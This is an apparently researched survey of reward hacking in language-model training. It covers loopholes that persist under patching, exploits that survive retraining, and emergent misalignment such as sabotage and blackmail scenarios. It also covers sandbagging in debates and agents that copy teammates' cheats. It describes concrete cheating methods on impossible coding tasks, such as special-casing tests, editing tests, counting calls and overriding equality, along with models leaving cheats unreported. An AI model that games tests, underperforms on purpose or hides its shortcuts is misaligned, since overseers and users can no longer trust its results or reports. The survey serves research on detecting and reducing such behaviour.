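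Across the 32 historical systems, the trained model found loopholes matching 61.25% of the real amendments, which Liu and colleagues had removed from the rules. Much of this needed no training, since the untrained model matched 53.75% when sampled equally often with no patches. The model may have read about many of these loopholes, which are publicly documented. When shown the growing list of patches, the untrained model matched only 42.81%, so the weight updates did help the model search for loopholes as patches were added. But on the planted and fictional loopholes, training did no better than the best training-free method.

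The reward design also favours new loopholes. A plan that violates a patch gets zero, while one that complies gets between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on its rank within its group, or between 1 and 2 if it beats the best score so far. The reward is therefore highest for a plan that gets around every patch and outscores all earlier plans. SocioHack counts the loopholes found but does not measure how often the model switches to plans that respect the purpose of the rules. The results show that a model can keep finding loopholes under patching when the reward favours ever higher scores, but they give little evidence about whether patching would restore honest behaviour if the reward also strongly rewarded it.

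Liu and colleagues also varied the penalties in the scoring system, such as 100 points off for a suspended account, from zero to 20 times their original size. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the share of amendments matched. This is a weak test of punishing exploits, because the penalties apply to bad outcomes, and a loophole that avoids those outcomes goes unpunished. The reward also depends on how plans compare, so multiplying a penalty by 20 matters only if it changes their order or whether one beats the record. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* notes the risk that agents penalized for the exploit itself can learn to hide it instead of stopping.

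Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point also made little difference. In three of the historical systems, models trained without the penalty matched 70% of amendments on average. With penalties between 0.001 and 0.5, the average stayed between 67% and 73%.

In five systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round | Real amendments matched |
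|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The total number of loopholes kept rising through all 100 rounds, but the model changed its behaviour less than that total suggests. Many later plans, including some in the drug patent and credit card systems, used the same mechanism as an earlier exploit and changed only the wording to satisfy the patch. In these cases the patch had not closed the exploit, so the model's behaviour was closer to persisting with an old exploit than to switching to a new one.

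The patches made success harder. In four of the five systems, the pass rate in the last round was zero. If it stayed at zero, the model would have no reward left to learn from, but a single round is not much evidence that it would stay there.

Because language models both simulate and judge, Liu and colleagues checked them against people. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93 of 100 plan-amendment pairs. In a sample of the simulator's interpretations of the plans, people accepted 89.8%. These checks support the counts of loopholes, but they can't show that a plan would work against a real institution.

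### When closing an exploit leads to honest work

Closing an exploit is most likely to work before training has rewarded it. Wu and Tang's models learned to solve more problems when they trained without write access. When they had write access at test time, Phi rewrote the tests on only 2.5% of problems and Llama on 1.9%. Similarly, no exploit took hold in any of Lyu and colleagues' runs with xVerify, a judge that accepted each of the nonsense strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

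The results are more mixed when a check blocks cheating but an easy solution still earns almost as much reward as a good one. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to speed up programs by writing kernels in the Triton language. An earlier project, AutoTriton, had given zero reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. Its released model still cheated in about 10% of cases on one set of tasks, for instance by writing a kernel and never calling it. The Dr. Kernel team instead recorded which kernels ran and rejected any code that ran none.

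With this check in place, the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the original rose steadily, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model had stopped cheating, but it had started writing kernels for trivial operations, such as a simple sum, and leaving the slow parts of the program unchanged, which wasn't what the designers wanted.

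The reward helps explain why. In each round of revision, a correct program earned 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, and an incorrect program earned nothing. A trivial kernel that saved no time earned 2, while one that ran 1.2 times as fast earned 2.2. If the trivial kernel always works, the faster one has to work about 91% of the time to earn as much on average. The developers later changed the reward to favour kernels that deal with the slow operations.

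The larger model in *Kevin* behaved similarly, combining simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones to the existing library. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any answer that still called the library's operations.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of gaps in the environment, and notes that the two overlap. A developer can usually close a gap in the environment, for example by rejecting kernels that never run, without changing what the reward is for. But if the reward itself favours trivial solutions, the developer also has to change the reward.

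A training environment with one loophole often has others, so closing one may just lead a model to the next. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to repair or write software but instead took existing solutions from the project's version history, build files, and a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all of these sources, along with installed copies of the projects. If they had removed only the version history, an agent could still have copied from the build files.

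Xiaomi's developers had an agent check each coding environment for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) for known exploits and search for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up had missed. They continued until the agent could find no working exploit in any environment. This leaves the model fewer ways to earn reward without doing the task, although a stronger model might still find exploits that the agent missed.

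### Substitution among the biases of a reward model

For questions without a checkable answer, developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score answers. Reward models tend to give higher scores for some features, especially length, even when those features don't make the answer better. If developers remove the reward for length, the model in training may start to exploit another feature.

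In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token, the unit of text a language model produces. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

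A simplified example shows how removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedging takes extra words. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.6 per unit of confidence, and the KL penalty has a strength of 1. Under the best policy, average length rises by $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$ and average confidence by $0.6 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.1$. If the developers cancel the reward for length, average length instead ends up 0.3 below the starting model's and average confidence 0.6 above. The reward for confidence is the same in both cases, but the reward for length had offset most of its effect by favoring longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

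Confidence can also rise without being rewarded. Suppose the penalty is strong enough that each unit of length lowers the reward by 1 point, and the reward model ignores confidence. Confidence still rises by 0.5, because shorter answers tend to be more confident. The results of Lamparth and colleagues fit either explanation. The fall in accuracy may also have a simpler cause, if shorter answers leave the model less room to work out the facts.

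Under either explanation, developers could miss the change if they tested the reward model only on a fixed collection of answers, because the added confidence appears in what the newly trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that identical scores on a fixed collection can come from a successful correction, a shift to another bias or an overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer.

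Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. This mostly shows that researchers had not measured the other biases. In five of the 30, however, answer quality fell in at least one setting. In two of those five, the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods.

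## Does a learned exploit survive training in which it no longer pays?

Developers who find that a model has learned an exploit can close the exploit and continue training, or add safety training on other tasks. In the experiments published so far, such training reduced the unwanted behaviour, sometimes to zero on tests that resembled the new training, but some of the behaviour often remained on other tests.

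### Three outcomes that can look alike

Suppose a coding agent rewrote its tests in 60% of attempts before retraining and in none of 200 attempts afterward. It may have lost the tendency altogether, or only in situations that resemble the retraining. It may also still rewrite tests in any situation, but so rarely that 200 attempts are unlikely to include an example.

More attempts would help detect a rare exploit. If the agent rewrites its tests once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 200 attempts has an 82% chance of missing it. Finding no cases in $n$ attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/n$, or 1.5% for 200 attempts. Researchers can also compute how likely the retrained model is to write the same exploits, word for word, that the agent wrote before retraining, though this covers only those particular wordings.

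Extra attempts won't reveal an exploit that depends on a cue missing from the test, such as the sentence in the prompt that set off the hacking in *Countdown-Code*. To check for one, researchers need to recreate the original training conditions, including the prompts, files and tools, and make the exploit work again.

Another test is to reward the exploit again and compare how quickly its use increases in this model and in one that never learned it. The difference may be modest even if much of the tendency remains, because in the three-route illustration the time an exploit takes to become dominant depends only logarithmically on its starting frequency. Fast relearning also does not prove that the tendency survived, because a model might remember how an exploit works without having any tendency to use it.

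| State after retraining | Test resembling the retraining | Test recreating the original training | Speed of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency gone | No exploit, even in very many attempts | No exploit | As in a model that never learned it |
| Gone only in situations like the retraining | No exploit | Exploit is common | Fast where the original cues are present |
| Still present but rare | Exploit appears in a large enough sample | Exploit appears in a large enough sample | Probably faster than in a model that never learned it |

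Researchers also have to recognise the exploit if its form changes. Liu and colleagues found reworded exploits after repeated patching, and a search for the old wording would have missed them.

### What safety training leaves behind

In an early study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery of a user's political views. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, a situation it had not met in training. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. At that rate, a test of 500 attempts would find no tampering about half the time. Retraining the model not to exploit the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

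MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a clearer pattern in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about certain exploits, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those exploits worked. Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved badly in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

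They then applied ordinary safety training, in which a reward model scored the model's answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misaligned behaviour to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained, depending on the test, when the model carried out a task with tools or acted in a simulated workplace.

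*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes two agentic tests adapted from this work. In one, the model learns that a system able to detect its misalignment will soon start operating, and the model has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the system. In the other, the model assists with financial trading and could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role.

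A developer who tested this model only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked. But the figures measure misaligned behaviour in general, so they do not show how often the model still used the original coding exploits. The safety training also didn't return the model to the coding environments with the exploits closed. The result is evidence that training on chat does not always carry over to agentic work, but only indirect evidence about what happens to an exploit that is no longer rewarded.

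How much misalignment reward hacking causes also varies between experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic work with openly available code and models, and found low rates of misalignment with fairly wide error bars. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned exploits in particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, without becoming broadly misaligned. If hacking causes little misalignment, safety training has little to remove, and finding no misalignment afterwards is weak evidence that the training works.

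### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for a similar gap in an experiment where they controlled all the additional training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat answers. Both stages used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts and receives no reward.

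After 10,000 chat answers, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, or about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three training runs). GPT-4o without the extra training gave none. Very little of the misalignment had survived, and it appeared mainly when the prompt included a cue from the coding data.

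Mixing the two kinds of data in a single stage hid far more misalignment. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and 10% were chat, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% without the coding prompt but reached 25% with it. Even with only 20% insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was 22.3%. A model trained on a mixture can fit both kinds of example by behaving differently in each context, so the chat examples do little to change how it responds to code. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, a developer who adds safety training to a run where exploits still earn reward could get a model that passes ordinary tests but hacks on familiar coding tasks.

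Good behaviour can also partly survive training against it, on tasks unlike those in that training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a short set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained them in coding environments that rewarded hacking. These models learned to hack, as did the original gpt-oss-20b, whose hacking rate on one set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38% after the same reinforcement learning. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the models trained on the rules still hacked less than the model that had only the reinforcement learning.

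Another experiment by Khursheed and colleagues suggests that earlier training can leave a trace in a model's reasoning even after its behaviour has changed. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. By the end, the models trained on the rules answered these requests nearly as often as the original model. But their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning.

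Context-dependent misalignment resembles renewal, in which an animal's extinguished response returns in a different setting. In both cases, the later training changes behaviour mainly in the setting where it took place, and cues from the earlier setting can bring the old behaviour back without any new reward, so a test in the retraining setting overstates how much has changed. But an animal undergoing extinction makes the old response and receives nothing, whereas Anthropic's chat training gave the model no chance to try its coding exploits and fail. The coding environments had also never rewarded most of the behaviour that returned on the agentic tests.

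### Why penalised behaviour can survive

Even if training does penalise a behaviour, the penalty may not change it everywhere. Brown, Kirch and colleagues divide the way reinforcement learning removes a behaviour into five steps:

1. Training includes tasks on which the model would show the behaviour.
2. On those tasks, the model sometimes does something else.
3. The alternative earns a different reward.
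4. The algorithm turns that difference into a change in the weights.
5. The change carries over to other tasks.

If any step fails, the behaviour can survive, whether or not the model knows it is being trained. Training on chat alone fails at step 1 because it leaves out agentic tasks, so behaviour on those tasks improves only if what the model learns from chat carries over. Step 3 fails when a checker wrongly passes an exploit. Under GRPO, step 4 fails when every attempt in a group gets the same score.

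Brown and colleagues arrived at these steps after a 2026 experiment in which sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, persisted even though the first four steps worked. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 30 billion weights to answer multiple-choice exam questions incorrectly in every subject. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in debates between two copies of itself. One copy proposed an answer, the other criticised it, and a judge rewarded one at the other's expense. The system prompt instructed both copies to sandbag on health questions and answer the rest normally.

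Accuracy on the other questions recovered towards its level before the model learned to answer wrongly, but accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly. The debaters were bad at sandbagging, although the slow recovery at first looked like success. They often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge penalised them for it. They also followed the instruction less and less as training went on. Brown and colleagues checked whether the two copies were colluding and found that they agreed less often on health questions than on others.

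The share of health questions in training affected how quickly accuracy on them recovered. They made up about 14% of the original mix, or roughly 18 of the 128 debates in each training step. When they made up half, accuracy on health questions and on the others recovered at the same rate. When the researchers left health questions out of training, accuracy on them barely improved. Without the instruction to sandbag, the mix made no difference, and training on other subjects improved health answers almost as much as training on health questions did.

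Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. Normally, learning to answer one group of questions correctly also improves answers to the other. The instruction made the model begin its health answers by reasoning about sandbagging. The rest of each answer then followed text that was absent from its training on other subjects, so what it had learned there no longer carried over. The model then had to learn to answer health questions correctly from the health questions alone, and the original mix contained few of them.

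Obedience to the instruction on health questions probably doesn't explain this result alone, because it would likely have slowed recovery on those questions in the equal mix too, and it didn't. The researchers did not see the same effect when they had the model write a haiku before answering questions from the targeted group, so not every difference in the text splits learning in this way. They suspect that the extra reasoning has to be relevant to the answer, but they have not established this and say that another explanation may be better.

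The instruction also stayed in the prompt throughout, and the effect disappeared when Brown and colleagues removed it. The experiment therefore gives only limited evidence about exploits that a model learns from reward and uses without being told to. Such an exploit could split learning if the model reasons about it only on certain tasks, but the experiment did not test that.

### Noisy judges and long tasks

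In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues tested how the quality of the judge affects unlearning when the unwanted behaviour is in the model's weights rather than its prompt. A Llama model with 8 billion weights decided whether to accept another model's answers, half of which were lies. The researchers first fine-tuned it to accept whatever the other model said about health. It then caught 8% of lies about health, down from 56%, even though they used only questions it could answer correctly when asked directly.

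During reinforcement learning, a correct verdict earned a reward of 1. If the model accepted a lie about health, the judge gave it 0 with probability $c$ and mistakenly gave it 1 otherwise. Accepting the lie therefore earned $1-c$ on average, so rejecting it was always better, but by a smaller margin when the judge was weak. By the overtaking formula from the three-route illustration, unlearning would take ten times as long with a judge that catches 10% of these mistakes as with a perfect judge.

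Unlearning was slow even with a perfect judge. Over the last three measurements, the share of health lies caught rose from 58% to 64% to 74%, and was still rising when training ended after 6,380 steps. A model without the earlier fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% long before then. The gap between the two models grew as the judge got weaker. Brown and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that still updates the model when every attempt in a group fails, so the lack of such updates in ordinary GRPO does not explain the delay.

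A weaker judge in this experiment reduces the average penalty and makes the reward noisier, so the results can't separate the two effects. Brown and colleagues think the weaker penalty probably matters more. Recovery was slightly worse with language models as judges than with simulated judges that caught lies at the same rate, possibly because a language model tends to make the same mistake on the same question, so it never penalizes some lies. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation.

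In the debates, by contrast, the choice of judge had little effect, but extra rounds slowed recovery, slightly on ordinary questions and more on health questions. A long debate is rewarded only at the end, which makes it harder for the algorithm to reinforce the particular steps that led to a better answer. The two kinds of debate can also diverge more over extra rounds, which could increase generalisation splitting. The results with different mixes suggest that splitting explains most of the gap between health and ordinary questions, while sparse reward may explain the slower recovery on ordinary questions.

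### Hacking learned from honest answers

Retraining can increase hacking even when every answer used for it is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems together with their tests, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones. It did so in 28% of its answers. They sampled up to ten answers per problem, kept only those that solved the problem honestly, and checked the set with a second language model and by hand. The final set had 146 examples.

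Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the system prompt kept made it hack less on new problems of the same kind. Fine-tuning it on the same answers with the prompt removed made it hack more than it had before training. This increase was nearly as large as the one from keeping the prompt and training only on answers that hacked. But that comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because training with the prompt partly teaches the model to hack only when told to.

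The proposed cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. In half of the reasoning texts, the model mentioned the tests; in 32%, it said it intended to pass them; and in 20%, it noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered writing special cases to satisfy the wrong tests, then decided to implement the correct logic first. Because the system prompt was removed for fine-tuning, the model learned to think about passing faulty tests without being asked to, which could lead it to hack on a new problem.

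Models can also pick up traits from each other's text through patterns that have no visible connection to those traits, but this seems to happen mainly between closely related models. To test whether this explained the result, other OpenAI models were trained on the same honest answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so hidden patterns are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training on the final answers without the reasoning would have tested the proposed cause more directly, but this was not done.

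The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that retraining on honest answers would probably reduce hacking in a model that already hacks often, even if the answers contain suspicious reasoning. Such retraining is riskier for a model that rarely thinks about exploits. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hacked at the time. But it does show that a perfect check of final answers may not be enough, because training also strengthens the reasoning that led to them.

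### Training in a repaired environment

The most direct test of whether an exploit survives would be to train a model until it hacks, close the exploit while keeping everything else the same, continue training, and then reopen the exploit. None of the experiments above does all of this.

Jose and Stastny came close to testing this, because they built both a vulnerable and a repaired version of one environment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the system prompt gave hints about the available exploits. By the end, the models that learned to hack were hacking in nearly every attempt and scored higher on tests of misalignment. Closing all the exploits from the start of training kept other models from learning to hack, and they stayed less misaligned. Because those models never learned to hack, the comparison doesn't show whether closing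 the exploits later would reverse the hacking or the misalignment.

Whether an exploit survives could depend on how developers repair the environment. If a coding agent can still try to rewrite its tests but the attempt now fails, training can penalise those attempts. If the developers move the tests somewhere the agent cannot reach, it may stop trying without ever being penalised, and the tendency could return when it next finds tests it can edit. The repaired tasks also have to be solvable, because under GRPO the reward cannot weaken the exploit if every attempt at a task fails.

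## What do trained models do when a task cannot be done honestly?

A fixed-weight model that meets an impossible task does not have to cheat. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and one of the tests insists that 7 is not prime. It could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What the agent does | Likely test result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Makes the function return "not prime" for 7, or edits the test | Pass |
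| Honest refusal | Writes a correct function and reports that the test is wrong | Fail |
| Blind continuation | Keeps revising a correct function, although no revision can help | Fail |
| Simple error | Misunderstands the task or writes a faulty function | Usually fail, occasionally pass |

A pass nearly always means the agent cheated, but a fail could mean any of the other three, so a model that passes 54% of such tasks hasn't necessarily refused the other 46%.

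### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from two existing collections of coding tasks. They took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each solved with a single short program, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large open-source projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change alters the expected answer in a single test. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input.

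An agent can pass a one-off test by treating one input as a special case, but a conflicting pair of tests is harder to pass because it requires two different answers for the same input. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a program that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that was treated as equal to any text. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

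In these 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed about half of the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, where the agents had no tools and so could not edit the tests. Most models cheated more when they had tools, and Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mainly in setups with tools.

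Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original SWE-bench task, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found the opposite, with more cheating on harder tasks. An honest solution fails the impossible version however easy the original task was. On a hard task, though, the model may also fail the unchanged tests, in which case getting around the changed test isn't enough to pass.

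Some of the SWE-bench tasks are also unintentionally broken. Khursheed and colleagues left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's changes had damaged the test file, for example so that it no longer compiled. Zhong and colleagues had checked that each changed test rejected both the original repair and an empty one, but a test file that cannot run rejects everything, so it passes this check. The damage could raise the measured cheating rate, because an agent that reasonably repairs such a file might be counted as cheating, or lower it, because an agent that leaves the file alone will fail.

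Even a pass on an intact task can be hard to interpret. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database program use new setting names instead of outdated ones, but the changed test expected the outdated name to take priority. The model followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, and they included both kinds of case in their cheating rate.

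### Instructions and permission to stop

The strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them with the same prompt. Prompts mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Letting agents stop had a larger effect on some models. In the standard setup, an agent whose submission failed received the test results and had to continue, even though the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the cheating measured in the two OpenAI models therefore depended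 on a setup in which refusing did not end the task.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also greatly reduce cheating. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 one-off LiveCodeBench problems under several prompts. The model cheated on 22 with the standard prompt and on only one when the prompt also told it not to write special cases for tests. It cheated on eight when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on six when told either that a person would review the work or that "This session is recorded." None of these sentences measurably lowered its success on the original, solvable problems.

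### Newer models

Rates from different experiments are hard to compare because the tools and instructions differ. The table gives results from 2025 and 2026 for models working alone on ImpossibleBench tasks with one changed test.

| Model | Source | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-bench | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | LiveCodeBench, without tools | 2.9% |
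| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ghosh, 2026 | LiveCodeBench, with tools | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ghosh, 2026 | LiveCodeBench, with tools | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ghosh, 2026 | LiveCodeBench, with tools | 3.3% |

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. That pattern does not hold among the three newer Claude models. Across both kinds of task, Sonnet's cheating rate was 21.7%, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku. None of the three passed a conflicting task in 240 attempts. They were allowed to edit the tests, but whenever they cheated they wrote a special case, which can't satisfy two contradictory tests.

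*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates for a different set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when the prompt discouraged cheating (31.6%) than when the prompt was neutral (24%).

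Some newer models cheated less than their predecessors on the same tests, but Sonnet 5.5 still cheated on more than 40% of the one-off problems.

Ghosh asked the models for a final report after each task, and they mentioned the special case in all 55 cases of cheating. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text. A user who saw only the passing tests would not have known about the cheating without asking.

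A rule violation can also be closer to an honest attempt at a repair if the model discloses it. In an earlier experiment with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh's first prompt did not forbid editing the tests. In nine of 12 runs, the model edited a contradictory test, declared the task done and reported what it had changed. When the prompt forbade such edits and asked the model to say if the tests could not all pass, the model reported failure in all 12 runs.

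### Does repeated failure lead to cheating?

In April 2026, Anthropic published research on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. The researchers identified patterns of network activity for 171 emotion concepts, such as "happy" and "desperate" (The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*). They derived each pattern from 1,000 generated stories about the emotion (The Decoder, *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*).

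Such a pattern is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Researchers can measure how strongly the activity points in that direction at each moment, which shows whether the pattern accompanies a behaviour. To test whether it helps cause the behaviour, they can strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model works, which is called steering.

Some of the coding tasks in the research had requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as Claude's attempts failed. Eventually Claude identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and used a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property.

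Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. Under "desperate" steering, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a reader looking for emotional language could have missed the change. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern instead, the model sometimes wrote outbursts in capital letters.

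Anthropic uses "desperate" for a measurable pattern that affects Claude's behaviour, and says the pattern is not evidence of subjective experience. The Transmitter compares this with a computer's memory, which stores and retrieves information, though no one supposes the computer remembers as a person does. The steering experiments would give the same results whether or not the model had feelings, so they don't show that Claude feels desperate.

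They also don't show how much ordinary cheating this pattern explains. If failure gradually pushes a model towards cheating, cheating should follow a run of failures. In an analysis planned after the experiment, Ghosh compared the 55 cases of cheating with 305 attempts on one-off problems where the model did not cheat. When one attempt is picked at random from each group, the attempt with cheating has the longer run of failed tests about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Half of the cheating happened by the model's fourth turn, and in 16 cases the model wrote the special case before running any tests.

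Both results could be right, because the model discovers in different ways that the tasks are impossible. It can see a wrong expected answer by reading the test file, but it may find out that a time limit is unrealistic only by failing. The experiments also used different versions of Claude, and Ghosh did not measure the "desperate" pattern. The pattern may have been strong from the start in some runs, for example because the model had already noticed the contradiction.

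Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated slightly more when they could submit again after a failure, which suggests that failure has some effect. But more submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat, so the increase may not come from a change in the model's state.

### When agents see each other's work

The context that affects an agent can include other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each before running it. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

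The agents worked on LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench, almost all of which had one faulty test. They had instructions not to edit tests, bypass them or write special cases for them, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete a task as specified. An honest agent could therefore refuse, or submit correct code that failed the faulty test.

Working alone, the agents cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then placed them in teams of four or 16 that shared a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Vaid also added to the instructions that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the agents (133 of 408) cheated.

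The added sentence explains most of this increase. In another experiment, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that sentence, while agents in teams that had not read it cheated in 4 of 68. So telling an agent what the system would accept had a large effect, while placing it in a team that had not yet shared any work had little effect by itself.

After the first round, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The file contained the real work of teammates on the same problem, so an agent was more likely to see a cheat if the problem was one on which agents tended to cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by choosing what to put in the file:

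| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat thus made each of these models far more likely to cheat, and further examples added much less.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These reports are stronger evidence of honest refusal than a low pass rate, which could also occur if an agent failed to notice the fault or didn't know how to cheat. Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in these experiments, so the result may not hold for others.

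### What "accepted" and "rejected" tell an agent

In these experiments, the agent reads the word "accepted" in a file, where it usually describes a teammate's work rather than the agent's own. From this, the agent can see that a certain kind of solution passes and that the system has let it stand. The word is not a reward in the training sense, because it changes no weights.

The label could therefore act as permission, while the code beside it shows the agent how to cheat. Vaid found evidence that both matter. Reading only the sentence about acceptance, with no example, led many agents to cheat. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no label or author raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

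When the shared file contained a cheat, the "accepted" labels and the sentence explaining them each partly made up for the other's absence. With both present, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. Removing only the labels lowered this to 74, and removing only the sentence lowered it to 68. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 of 84 agents still copied it.

Changing the label to "rejected" reduced copying, but most agents still copied the cheat. Even adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate only lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. An agent can learn from the rejection that the cheat is unwanted, but it can still learn from the code how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass.

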